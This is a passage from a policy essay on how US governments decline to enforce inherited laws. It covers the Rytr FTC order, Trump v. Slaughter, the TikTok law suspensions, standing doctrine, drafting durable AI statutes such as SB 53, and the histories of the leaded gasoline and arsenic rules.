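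A government can also leave an agency's instructions unchanged but cut the staff who carry them out. President Reagan sought smaller budgets for agencies he disfavored, and enforcement fell by 70 percent or more at the agencies responsible for the environment, workplace safety and equal employment.

Smaller staff cuts are harder to interpret. In 2017 The Wall Street Journal reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, was on track to cut about 100 of the 1,377 people in its enforcement division. The SEC's budget document predicted a loss of 34. A federal hiring freeze caused part of the reduction, so the numbers alone don't show that anyone wanted fewer cases. An agency can also use a staff shortage to answer critics. Velikonja points out that a court order to enforce a law might achieve little, because the agency could blame its budget or report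 that it had found no violations.

Many agencies cannot bring criminal charges and have to refer suspected crimes to prosecutors. An agency can reduce prosecutions by making fewer referrals, without any change in Justice Department policy. The prisoners in *Heckler* had asked the FDA to make referrals, and the Court treated its refusal like any other decision not to enforce. Outsiders seldom learn when an agency decides not to refer a case.

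New officials can drop cases their predecessors started. Under Mulvaney, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau abandoned pending actions despite strong objections from its enforcement staff. The housing department's freeze covered about half a dozen fair housing investigations that the previous secretary had given the highest priority. Court files show when an agency drops a lawsuit, but an investigation that officials shelve before filing anything may leave no public record.

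### Reopening a settlement: the Rytr order

An agency can even undo enforcement that its previous leaders completed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the general federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, did this in a case against an AI company in December 2025.

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant, one feature of which drafted testimonials and product reviews. In September 2024, under President Biden, the FTC brought a complaint alleging that this feature generated false and deceptive reviews. The case was part of a group of AI cases called Operation AI Comply, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Rytr settled by accepting a consent order, a binding agreement that an agency can enforce. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reports that the order banned the company from offering the review service.

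In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which told the FTC to review all its final orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burden AI innovation. The FTC set the Rytr order aside on December 22, its first action under the plan, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The commission said that the facts alleged in the complaint did not amount to a violation of the law, and that the order burdened AI innovation without benefiting consumers. It objected to condemning a technology only because people might misuse it.

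The FTC's first reason would matter even to someone with no interest in promoting AI. People disagree about whether a toolmaker is responsible for false reviews that its customers publish, and a commission may conclude that its predecessors went too far. The FTC also publicly explained its decision, unlike an agency that lets cases lapse. The law firm Wiggin and Dana notes that the FTC also said it would still pursue those who use AI to break the law or deceive consumers about what their AI can do. One reopened order is not enough to tell whether the FTC has kept that promise.

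The decision was still hard to challenge, because Rytr had no reason to appeal its own release and people harmed by misconduct generally cannot sue an agency for declining to act. Only two of the FTC's five seats were filled at the time, both by Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025).

### Control over independent commissions

The FTC had so few members partly because President Trump had dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025. When Congress created the commission in 1914, it allowed presidents to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these. Slaughter was told her service was "inconsistent" with the administration's priorities, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down limits on removing FTC members* (2026). She sued and won in the lower courts,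 but in September 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove her while it considered the case.

The Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in the president's favor on June 29, 2026, by six votes to three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority saw the FTC as using executive power when it makes binding regulations, decides cases and sues in federal court. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives that power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove the people who use it. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners from removal without cause.

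The ruling itself covers only the FTC, but more than two dozen agencies have similar protections. The Congressional Research Service expects that the president can now remove members of most of these commissions at will. The Federal Reserve is an exception, because the Court upheld its governors' protection on the same day.

A new president can now replace commissioners who insist on enforcing a rule the president opposes, or who won't bring the cases the president wants. Slaughter's vote alone could not have saved the Rytr order, since the two Republicans would have outvoted her. Commissioners in the minority can still publish objections and alert Congress to a change, but the president can now remove them too.

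### The TikTok law

The clearest recent example of a suspended statute is a law Congress passed in 2024 requiring ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of the video app TikTok, to give up control of the app's American operations. If ByteDance did not do so by January 19, 2025, app stores could no longer distribute TikTok in the United States and hosting companies could no longer support it. Two days before the deadline, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law against a free speech challenge in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025).

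The outgoing Biden administration said the same day that it would not enforce the law, according to Techdirt's *SCOTUS* (2025). President Trump took office on January 20 and ordered the Attorney General not to enforce it for 75 days. The White House's *Application of Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to TikTok* says he did this because the law had taken effect a day before he became president, leaving him no time to assess the security risks or negotiate a solution.

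Four more orders followed. The last, *Executive Order 14352* (Trump, 2025), lists the earlier end dates as April 5, June 19, September 17 and December 16, 2025. Signed on September 25, it suspended enforcement for another 120 days, until January 23, 2026, so the suspensions ran for just over a year. According to CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban* (2026), the statute allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, and only if there was evidence of significant progress toward a sale.

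#### Promises to the companies

Apple and Google did not return TikTok to their app stores when Trump signed the first order. Press reports at the time attributed the delay to fears of liability (Geek News Central, 2025). The Justice Department wrote to both companies on January 30 to say that it would not penalize them. On February 11, Attorney General Bondi (2025) went further in *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*, telling them that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against them for the period of the suspension. The app reappeared in both stores two days later.

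Bondi sent similar assurances after the April extension, according to Engadget's *Here are the letters*. The September order directed the Attorney General to tell companies that they had not violated the law. Trump also claimed in the order that only the Attorney General could enforce the statute, and told her to defend that exclusive power against states and private parties.

The public learned the legal theory behind these promises in July 2025, when the Justice Department released the letters in response to a freedom of information request. *Justice Department Releases Letters Concerning PAFACAA Enforcement* (Rozenshtein, 2025) reports that Trump had determined that shutting TikTok down abruptly would interfere with his constitutional duties over national security and foreign affairs. In *The Government’s Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok* (2025), Rozenshtein objected that this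 theory would let a president cancel Congress's foreign affairs powers whenever they were inconvenient. The theory goes well beyond *Heckler*, which an agency relies on when it accepts that someone may have broken the law but chooses not to pursue them. The Justice Department instead told companies that they had done nothing unlawful.

#### How the suspension ended

TikTok completed a deal on January 22, 2026, a day before the last suspension expired, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). A new joint venture took over its American operations. Oracle, Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi firm MGX together own 45 percent, other investors hold about 35 percent, and ByteDance keeps 19.9 percent, just under the law's 20 percent cap.

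Whether the deal satisfies the statute is disputed. The law forbids any "operational relationship" between ByteDance and the new owners, including cooperation on the algorithm that recommends videos. Under the deal, the joint venture retrains and tests that algorithm on American users' data, but ByteDance reportedly still owns it and licenses it to the venture. Congress let the president decide what counts as a qualifying sale (CBS News, *TikTok finalizes deal with China to avoid U.S. ban*, 2026), and Trump had already approved the plan in his September order.

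Shareholders in two of TikTok's competitors, Alphabet and Meta, challenged the deal and the suspensions in March 2026, after the deal had closed. They also accuse Bondi of failing to investigate violations as the law requires (Fox Business, *Trump, Bondi sued over TikTok deal that allegedly 'subverted' congressional authority*, 2026). The Justice Department replied in June that they had sued too late and had suffered no injury that would entitle them to sue (Foretek, *DOJ Says Timing, Lack Of Injury Doom TikTok Deal Challenge*, 2026).

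Congress had set a 90-day limit on the negotiating period, so the results of the suspensions don't justify a longer one. A defender could argue that the suspensions worked, because an immediate ban would have cut off about 170 million users and the delay produced a company with mostly American owners. Those results would justify more time if Congress had left the length of the period open.

### Liability under a later government

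Companies may keep obeying an unenforced rule because a later government can sue over what they did in the meantime. Federal law generally gives the government five years from a violation to seek civil penalties. A presidential term lasts four years, so the next president has about a year to sue even over a violation committed on the first day of the previous term.

| Date of violation | Five-year limit expires | Time left for a president who takes office on January 20, 2029 |
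|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | January 20, 2030 | One year |
| January 22, 2026 | January 22, 2031 | Two years |
| January 19, 2029 | January 19, 2034 | The whole four-year term |

The risk is much smaller if the same party wins the next election. If a president with different priorities does not take office until January 20, 2033, the five-year limit will have expired for every violation before January 20, 2028.

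Companies cannot count on the law lapsing through disuse. American courts have been reluctant to accept long nonenforcement as a defense, partly because an agency may have lacked the money to enforce the law. Velikonja says nonenforcement would have to last a decade or more for such a defense, which is longer than two presidential terms.

A written promise offers better protection, but its strength is uncertain. Bondi based hers on the Attorney General's authority over federal litigation, including the power to make settlements that limit what later officials can do. A later attorney general could argue that there was no lawsuit to settle. Price (2020) writes in *The Enforcement Mess* that officials cannot use internal measures to restrict their own discretion too sharply. Courts have protected some people who relied on official assurances and refused to protect others. If officials have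 only hinted that they won't bring cases, a company may struggle to prove that it had any assurance.

None of this guarantees compliance. Velikonja warns that some firms may put off costly improvements because they expect the rules to change at the next election. A company that gives little enough weight to the chance of a later lawsuit will break the rule, particularly if its competitors already do.

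### How much discretion a government should have

The legal scholar Zachary Price argues in *Defeasibility of Enforcement Discretion*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that the Constitution presumes officials may decline to enforce a law in a particular case but may not, for policy reasons, exempt a whole category of people or promise in advance not to enforce it. Congress can widen or narrow this discretion by statute. The TikTok orders fit badly with Price's view, because they exempted every company in advance and Congress had set how long a delay could last.

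Defenders of broad discretion argue that agencies have limited resources and must choose their cases. Nielson, in *How Agencies Choose Whether to Enforce the Law*, calls nonenforcement often beneficial and in any case inevitable. A general prohibition may also cover conduct that its drafters never had in mind. An agency's choice of cases will reflect somebody's priorities, and there is a democratic argument that they should be the elected president's. Chief Justice Roberts relied on this argument in *Slaughter*, writing that officials whom the president can remove stay accountable to the president, and the president to the people (Texas Public Radio, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). Justice Sotomayor answered in dissent that the Court had turned the president's duty to carry out the laws into a license to defy them.

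The democratic argument for non-enforcement is strongest when a government announces its priorities, because voters and legislators can't respond to a change they don't know about. Obama's Justice Department, for example, publicly relaxed its enforcement of federal marijuana laws, and Congress later supported the change by barring the department from spending money to block states' more lenient policies.

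Presidents have had less formal control over enforcement than over new rules, according to Andrias (2013), a law professor who had worked in Obama's White House. The White House reviews significant rules through a formal process, but it has often influenced enforcement through appointments and budgets. Andrias finds that George W. Bush controlled enforcement more than many earlier presidents did. She argues that agencies can nullify a statute by ignoring their duty to enforce it. *Trump v. Slaughter* gives the president more power over the officials who enforce the law, but it does not require the White House to disclose how it uses that power.

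Velikonja would require agencies to give reasons for any large change in enforcement, including an increase. The SEC provides examples in both directions. Mary Jo White, who became its chair in 2013, announced a crackdown on even minor violations, and the number of Wall Street firms that paid at least $1 million to settle cases rose from 21 in 2013 to 42 in 2016. Under her successor, Jay Clayton, the SEC brought three such cases in the four months after September 2017, nearly 70 percent below the average rate for 2013–2016. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, and Velikonja does not claim that the SEC had adopted a secret policy. But White had announced her change, and Congress could question her about it, while the SEC's leaders under Clayton denied that anything had changed.

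Velikonja would rather have Congress and the press oversee enforcement than have judges set enforcement levels. Judges would have to decide how large a decline is unlawful and how to make an unwilling agency act. She concedes, though, that Congress may do little when the president's party controls it. Agencies already report on their enforcement, but they tend to choose the statistics that are easiest to manipulate. She suggests that they publish the raw data on their cases so that outsiders can count for themselves.

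## Who can compel enforcement, and how laws are written to last

People who want a government to enforce a rule it dislikes can go to court or to Congress. American courts will order an agency to carry out a specific duty it has neglected, but they seldom order it to pursue lawbreakers. Congress can expose nonenforcement and make it politically damaging, but it cannot bring enforcement cases itself. How much either can do depends largely on how the legislature drafted the law.

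### Suing over a missed duty

Section 706(1) of the Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The leading case on its limits is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). Environmental groups sued the Bureau of Land Management for letting off-road vehicles damage land in Utah that Congress might later protect as wilderness. By statute, the Interior Secretary "shall" manage such land to keep it suitable for protection.

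The Court ruled unanimously against the groups. Justice Scalia wrote that a court can compel only a discrete action that the law requires. The statute set a goal but left the bureau to decide how to reach it, and a judge who ordered the bureau to meet that goal would have to supervise its daily work. The groups also relied on the bureau's own plan, which promised to monitor vehicle damage. Scalia read the promise as a statement of priorities that depended on whether the bureau had the money and whether other work was more urgent. He warned that agencies would write vaguer plans if courts enforced such promises.

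Deadlines are easier to enforce. Scalia's example was a 1996 law that gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) six months to issue rules on connecting telephone networks. A court could have ordered the commission to issue the rules, but could not have dictated their content. Similarly, a court could enforce an AI law that required an agency to publish a testing standard by a certain date, but probably not one that required the agency to keep advanced AI safe. A reluctant government could still meet the deadline with a weak standard, and opponents would need a second lawsuit to challenge its content.

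### Citizen suits

Some statutes allow citizen suits, in which private people or groups sue a violator directly or sue an agency that has failed to perform a mandatory duty. The Clean Air Act allows both. In 2026, environmental and health groups used it to enforce the soot standard that the EPA was trying to abandon.

The EPA had until February 7, 2026, to identify the areas that violated the soot standard, and it missed the deadline. Inside Climate News' *EPA Violated Key Soot Standard in Clean Air Act, Court Rules* (2026) reports that 17 organizations sued in April after the EPA failed to answer their notice letter. The agency asked the court to pause the case and said it needed 18 months to finish. The judge ruled against the EPA on July 17 because the agency did not dispute that it had failed to perform a mandatory duty, according to ELR's *Alliance of Nurses for Healthy Environments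 v. Zeldin* (2026). He set a new deadline of February 6, 2027.

The groups won within about three months, which is fast for a lawsuit against the government. But the new deadline is almost a year after the original one, and identifying polluted areas is only an early step, which regulators must complete before they can use some of the Act's tools for reducing pollution.

### When an agency abandons a law

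*Heckler v. Chaney* left open an exception for extreme nonenforcement, using wording from a case about segregated schools. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars racial discrimination in programs that receive federal money. By February 1970 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare had concluded that ten states were running segregated college systems, and it gave each state 120 days to submit a plan to desegregate. Five states ignored the request and five sent unacceptable plans, but the department started no proceedings and kept funding all ten.

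In *Adams v. Richardson* (1973), the D.C. Circuit upheld most of a lower court's order requiring the department to act, including against 74 school districts, but allowed more time for colleges. The judges distinguished the department's inaction from a prosecutor's choice of whom to charge. Title VI required the department to enforce the law and specified how. The plaintiffs were also challenging a general policy, not a few decisions within a working program, and the department was itself funding the segregated schools.

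After the plaintiffs won, the district judge found in 1975 and again in 1977 that the department was still falling short, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Adams v. Richardson*. He dismissed the case in 1987. In 1990 the appeals court, in an opinion by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, held that the plaintiffs had no legal basis for asking a court to spend years monitoring federal enforcement as a whole.

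Agencies can also easily avoid the exception. An agency can bring a few minor cases each year and deny that it has abandoned the law. If it never announces a policy, there is little evidence that it "consciously and expressly" adopted one.

### Who may sue

Anyone who sues in federal court must have standing, meaning an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order can remedy. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Texas* (2023) made standing a serious obstacle to lawsuits over weak enforcement. In 2021 the Biden administration told immigration officers to prioritize arresting suspected terrorists, dangerous criminals and recent arrivals. Texas and Louisiana sued, citing two statutes under which officers "shall" arrest certain other immigrants. A trial judge found that the policy cost the states money for prisons and social services.

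Eight justices agreed that the states could not sue. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, accepted that the states had lost money. But he found no tradition of federal courts ordering the government to arrest or prosecute more people, and held that "shall" alone does not entitle anyone to such an order. Congress would at least have to specify who may sue and authorize judges to order more enforcement. He did not decide whether that would be enough, and noted that such a law might intrude on the president's constitutional powers.

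The majority said its ruling covered only arrest and prosecution policies. Justice Gorsuch, who ruled against the states because a court order could not fix their injury, found this limit odd. He wrote that the president's discretion extends to the enforcement of all federal laws. Most AI rules carry civil penalties, so it is uncertain how far the ruling applies to them.

The groups in the soot case had members living in polluted areas, but an AI safety rule meant to prevent a rare catastrophe gives each person only a small and uncertain benefit. Few people could show that an agency's failure to check one developer's safety plan injured them. A rival company that paid to comply might have a clearer financial injury, but it could still lose because courts do not treat a wish to see others regulated as an interest that a statute protects.

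### The case for ordinary court review

Before *United States v. Texas*, Walters (2016) argued in *The Judicial Role in Constraining Presidential Nonenforcement Discretion* that courts could review more nonenforcement than most scholars assumed. He wanted them to use ordinary administrative law instead of the constitutional duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Every day, officials make hundreds or thousands of decisions not to enforce the law. If each one might violate the Constitution, Walters argued, judges would avoid a flood of cases by deferring to the government in all of them.

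Administrative law gives judges what Walters calls "safety valves" for dismissing routine complaints. A plaintiff must challenge a final decision and have an interest that the statute protects. Judges can also defer heavily when an agency is choosing how to use limited staff, and examine more closely a policy that exempts a whole class of violators. Walters reads *Heckler* as covering mainly individual decisions under statutes that don't specify when the agency must act. When an agency tells staff in a memo to ignore certain violations, that looks more like a rule, and courts already review refusals to make rules.

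Walters's main example is *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The EPA under George W. Bush had rejected a petition to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, partly because it thought regulation might interfere with climate negotiations. The Supreme Court held that the agency had to give reasons based on the Clean Air Act. Bush soon ordered agencies to work on emission rules, although most of the progress came under Obama. Walters infers that courts can constrain presidents if they intervene rarely. He supports this with three prominent cases, which show that courts sometimes succeed but not how often.

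*United States v. Texas* weakens Walters's proposal, because a court won't decide whether the agency acted reasonably if the plaintiff lacks standing. But the majority distinguished *Massachusetts v. EPA*, which concerned a petition for a new rule rather than an enforcement decision. Someone who cannot make an agency sue an AI developer might therefore petition the agency to write or update a rule, and challenge a refusal.

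Lawsuits to compel enforcement can also fail when there is no final decision for a court to review, as the dispute over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows. When Russell Vought took over as acting director in February 2025, he closed its headquarters and told staff to stop working, according to American Banker's *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*. The employees' union and others sued. A trial judge found that the leadership had decided to shut the bureau down and blocked mass layoffs. In August 2025 a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government. Its *NTEU Opinion* (2025) held that claims over lost jobs belonged in a separate system for federal employees, and that the other plaintiffs had not identified a final decision that a court could review.

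The full appeals court set that ruling aside and reheard the case. On June 19, 2026, it refused to let the administration immediately cut about two-thirds of the bureau's staff (Cai, 2026, *Federal court blocks Trump from enacting new plans to slash consumer watchdog*). It sent the case back to the trial judge without deciding how far a president may shrink an agency that Congress created. The latest plan would keep about 556 employees, compared with 1,723 originally (Mondaq, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back To District Court*). If the panel's view eventually prevails, it will be harder to sue officials who dismantle an agency without recording a decision than officials who announce one.

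### What Congress can do from January 2027

In *United States v. Texas*, Justice Kavanaugh pointed critics of weak enforcement to Congress, which can use oversight, spending, legislation and Senate confirmations. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027. WilmerHale puts their majorities at 256 seats to 169 in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate, which leaves ten House seats and one Senate seat unaccounted for.

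Majorities can investigate without Republican votes. WilmerHale expects them to ask the Commerce Department how it decided which chip sales to allow, whether political or industry pressure influenced those decisions, and how it stops buyers from reselling chips to restricted users. WilmerHale also expects questions about the federal office that tests AI models, which has changed its name twice since it began as the AI Safety Institute. Lawmakers may ask what testing the office still does and whether staff changes have reduced its independence.

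Committees can back such questions with subpoenas, but an administration can resist them for a long time. Congress can refer an official for criminal contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Congress can also sue, which is slow. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019 and heard his testimony in June 2021, after the government had changed. AI companies may be a quicker source, because they hold their own records of dealings with officials and have more to lose from defying Congress.

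Congress has more leverage through spending bills, which can set money aside for enforcement or forbid an agency from spending any to weaken a rule. But these bills need the president's signature and usually 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to bargain. They could refuse to pass a bill, at the risk of a shutdown that would also interrupt enforcement. Even an agency with enough money can decide not to open a case.

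New laws face the same obstacles. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each house, so Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and a dozen Republican senators. The Senate majority can reject nominees on its own, including Trump's June 2026 choice to lead the consumer bureau, a vocal critic of the agency. But rejecting a nominee may achieve little if an acting official stays in charge, as Vought did.

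Inspectors general, the auditors who work inside federal agencies, can examine internal records and tell Congress what they find. They could establish why an investigation into chip smuggling stalled, for example, but they cannot order the agency to resume it. The president can also remove them. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. The Government Accountability Office is harder for a president to control because it belongs to Congress, but it too depends on agencies' cooperation. American Banker reports that the consumer bureau's leaders refused to cooperate with the office's review in 2025.

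### Drafting a law to survive a hostile government

The simplest way for legislators to make a law harder to neglect is to write that an agency "shall" enforce it, not that it "may". The TAKE IT DOWN Act, for example, gives online platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent, and provides that the FTC "shall enforce" that duty. But the commission must do so in the same manner as it enforces its other laws, which leaves its usual discretion in place. After *Norton* and *United States v. Texas*, "shall" adds little legal force unless the law also requires a specific action and identifies who may sue.

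A fixed deadline helps only if it binds the agency. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a removal process, but set no deadline for the FTC to inspect anyone or bring a case. By contrast, California's SB 53 requires the state's emergency services office to report every year on serious AI safety incidents, beginning January 1, 2027.

Dedicated funding protects an agency from annual budget fights. Congress let the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve, but only when its director requests it. Russell Vought, the bureau's acting director, refused to request more, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Mixed Messages on CFPB Set for Grilling by Full DC Court*. The bureau received $145 million in January 2026, after a judge ruled that the administration could not let it run out of cash, according to Law360's *National Treasury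 Employees Union, et al v. Russell Vought, et al*. Automatic payments would have avoided the dispute. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives the FTC no dedicated money.

A law is also safer if it has several enforcers who answer to different voters. The European Union's AI Act divides enforcement between the European Commission and national authorities. Under California's SB 53, only the state attorney general can seek civil penalties. Splitting enforcement of a federal law between the FTC and the Justice Department now adds little protection, because the president can remove the leaders of both.

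A private right to sue lets a plaintiff take a violator to court directly, without having to compel the government to act. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which covers the face scans used in facial recognition, lets people claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. But private lawyers choose cases for the likely payout and may ignore a dangerous practice that has not yet hurt anyone. SB 53 gives the public no right to sue over breaches of its safety duties, though it lets some employees of AI developers sue if their employer punishes them for reporting serious risks.

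Finally, a law can require officials to publish what they do to enforce it. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to post the results of bias audits, but it does not require the city to publish its record of complaints and penalties. That is one reason the weak enforcement became known only through a state audit. The EU's AI Act requires member states to tell the Commission each year what fines they have issued.

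### Durable laws and outdated thresholds

A law that can survive a hostile government can also stay in force after it stops being useful. AI changes quickly, so a detail that seemed sensible when legislators wrote it may soon cover the wrong products. Compute thresholds are a good test case. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). Developers can measure the number of operations before they release a model, and more computing power has generally produced more capable models.

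Better training methods can weaken that link, because they let developers build more capable models with the same computing power. Anthropic said in December 2026 that it had trained most of its 2026 models with under 10^26 operations, so a threshold at that level can miss much of what a leading developer releases.

Under SB 53, a company counts as a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, even one model above the law's compute threshold. The total includes compute used for later fine-tuning as well as the training run, so a company's own figure may differ from the legal one. If the developer and its affiliates together also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, the developer must publish a safety framework and follow it.

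Some duties nevertheless depend on the individual model. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. A model below the threshold needs no report, even if it is more capable than an older model that needed one. A company that never crosses the threshold has no frontier developer duties, however capable its models become. A law can therefore lose much of its effect even if its text and the government's willingness to enforce it stay the same.

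Legislators can keep the duties in the statute and make the compute threshold easier to change. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission change the Act's threshold, currently 10^25 operations.

Deacon, in *Administrative Forbearance* (2016), defends a broader power, in which Congress expressly allows an agency to switch off statutory duties that no longer make sense. The FCC used such a power in 2015, when it brought internet providers under telephone law but exempted them from many of its requirements. An agency that uses this power acts openly, and opponents can immediately challenge its reasons in court. They usually cannot do so when an agency just stops enforcing a law. Critics answer that the power amounts to repealing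 laws without Congress, and that officials may use it to favor powerful companies.

Forbearance can release harmless models from a threshold that is too low, but it cannot extend a law to dangerous models that a high threshold misses. An agency with power to change the threshold could do both, but a government that opposed the law could then raise the threshold until no developer was covered. A legislature could reduce that risk by setting a maximum threshold in the statute and requiring the agency to justify any increase with evidence that a court can review.

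## Why some governments kept rules they had opposed

Governments sometimes keep an inherited rule they had opposed, even without a court order. New evidence may show that the rule does more good than its critics believed. Companies that have already paid for the equipment they need to comply may want their competitors to bear the same cost. Repeal may turn out to be unpopular, or the agency may never write a replacement. These causes often overlap, so it can be hard to tell which one kept a particular rule in place.

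### Leaded gasoline

Refiners began adding lead to gasoline in the 1920s as a cheap way to raise its octane and improve engine performance. The EPA first limited lead in 1973, mainly to secure a supply of unleaded fuel for cars with catalytic converters, because lead ruins the converters. When Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981, large refiners had to keep lead to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon across all their gasoline, leaded and unleaded. Small refiners had looser limits until October 1982, when they would have to meet the same standard.

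In August 1981 the White House announced a review of the limits on lead in gasoline, and all sides expected it to weaken them, according to Loeb's *Leading the Charge*. *The Role of Economic Analysis in Shaping Environmental Policy* (Fraas, 1991) reports that refiners said the limits cost them up to $1 billion a year. In February 1982 the EPA asked for comments on relaxing the limits, either for all refiners or only for small ones, and proposed suspending the small refiners' deadline.

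The comments were heavily against relaxing the limit, including all 60 from independent health professionals and all 32 from state and local governments, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Small Refiner Lead Phase-down Task Force v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1983). The health evidence had also become much stronger. A national survey showed that average blood lead levels fell from 16 micrograms per deciliter to less than 10 between 1976 and 1980, while lead use in gasoline fell by about half. Blood lead also peaked every summer, when refiners used the most lead. Paint and food, the other main sources, could not explain that pattern because exposure to them was roughly constant all year.

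In October 1982 the EPA tightened the rule by limiting refiners of all sizes to 1.10 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline, although small ones had until July 1983 to comply. The old limit was 0.5 grams, but refiners had been able to bring down their average by selling more unleaded fuel. The EPA estimated that lead use in 1990 would be 58 percent lower than under the old standard.

Some of the largest refiners now wanted the limits. They had already invested in ways to make high-octane gasoline with less lead, and Newell and Rogers (2003) argue in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* that these refiners saw a competitive advantage in keeping the rule and ending the exemptions for small refineries. When small refiners sued over the new rule, Exxon, Texaco, Gulf and Sun sided with the EPA. The D.C. Circuit upheld the 1.10 limit but struck down a temporary limit for small refiners, mainly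 because the EPA had not given proper notice of it.

The 1982 rule also let a refinery that used less lead than its limit sell the difference to one that needed more time or equipment. Newell and Rogers write that this trading helped the administration save face, because it could present a stricter rule as a market-based policy. They add that trading probably increased violations and made the rule harder to enforce.

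The sharpest cut came in 1985, after EPA economists had compared the costs and benefits of going much further. According to Fraas, *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985) estimated benefits of $8.5 billion between 1985 and 1992, against refining costs of $2.6 billion. Lower vehicle maintenance costs made up $4.1 billion of the benefits and children's health $2.5 billion. Even without the maintenance savings, the benefits exceeded the costs by $1.8 billion.

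On March 4, 1985, the EPA announced that the limit on lead in gasoline would fall from 1.10 grams per gallon to 0.50 in July and to 0.10 in January 1986. Lead use was falling more slowly than the agency had predicted in 1982, partly because drivers were putting cheaper leaded gasoline into 16 percent of the vehicles that needed unleaded (EPA 1985). *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (EPA Journal, 1985) reports that the agency expected the new limit to bring 172,000 children below the blood lead level at which federal health officials recommended further testing. Refiners that cut lead early could save allowances for later, which the EPA expected to reduce their costs by more than $200 million.

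The cost-benefit study helps explain the size of the 1985 cut, but the administration had already changed course in 1982. In August of that year, the EPA cited the health evidence when it proposed to tighten the limit for large refiners, while offering small ones a much looser limit of 2.50 grams. In October it dropped the looser limit, partly because it considered that limit unfair to the small refiners' competitors. This sequence suggests that the health evidence best explains why the EPA tightened the rule at all. The large refiners' interests may help explain why it applied the same limit to everyone. Loeb puts more weight on public opinion, but much of the public opposition drew on the same health evidence.

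### Arsenic in drinking water

In its last days in office, the Clinton administration approved a rule lowering the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion, set in 1942, to 10. The Federal Register published the rule on January 22, 2001, two days after George W. Bush became president. Water systems had until 2006 to comply.

On March 20, three days before the rule would have taken effect, the new EPA administrator, Christie Whitman, announced a delay. Science News' *Oops! Tougher arsenic rule retracted* (2001) reports that she agreed the limit should be below 50 parts per billion but said it was unclear whether it had to be as low as 10. The EPA later extended the delay to February 2002 and asked for comments on limits of 3, 5, 10 and 20 parts per billion. It left the 2006 compliance date unchanged.

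The objections about cost were serious. *Arsenic in Drinking Water* (Tiemann, 2002) reports the EPA's estimate that the arsenic rule would cost $181 million a year and prevent 21 to 30 deaths from bladder and lung cancer. That is roughly $6 million to $9 million per death avoided, before counting health benefits that the agency could not quantify. An association of water utilities put the annual cost at $600 million. About 97 percent of the systems likely to exceed the limit served fewer than 10,000 people, and the EPA expected average costs for systems of that size to range from $38 to $327 per household a year.

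The delay was still unpopular. In July the House of Representatives voted 218 to 189 to require the limit of 10, with 19 Republicans in favor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Measure to Cut Arsenic in Water* (2001). Polls consistently showed most Americans thought the administration should have kept the Clinton limit. A regional association of water utilities in California and Nevada also supported the limit and complained that the delay left too little time to comply. The Senate then voted for a new standard with only one senator against, according to News on 6's *Senate votes for new arsenic standards for drinking water* (2001). The Senate version did not specify a number.

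Whitman had meanwhile asked three expert panels to review the health risks, costs and benefits. The health panel's report, the National Research Council's *Arsenic in Drinking Water* (2001), reviewed four major new studies of arsenic and internal cancers. Three, from Chile and Taiwan, confirmed a link. The fourth, from Utah, found none, but it had compared people whose religion forbids smoking with the state's whole population. The panel judged it too limited to use in estimating risk. The panel concluded that drinking water with 3 parts per billion of arsenic every day raises a person's lifetime risk of bladder or lung cancer by about 1 in 1,000. The cost panel found the EPA's cost estimate credible, given the uncertainties.

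On October 31, 2001, Whitman announced that the limit would stay at 10. She said it protected public health and was affordable, according to the EPA's *Drinking Water Arsenic Rule History*. Eight days later, Congress approved a spending bill that barred the EPA from using the bill's funds to delay the January rule.

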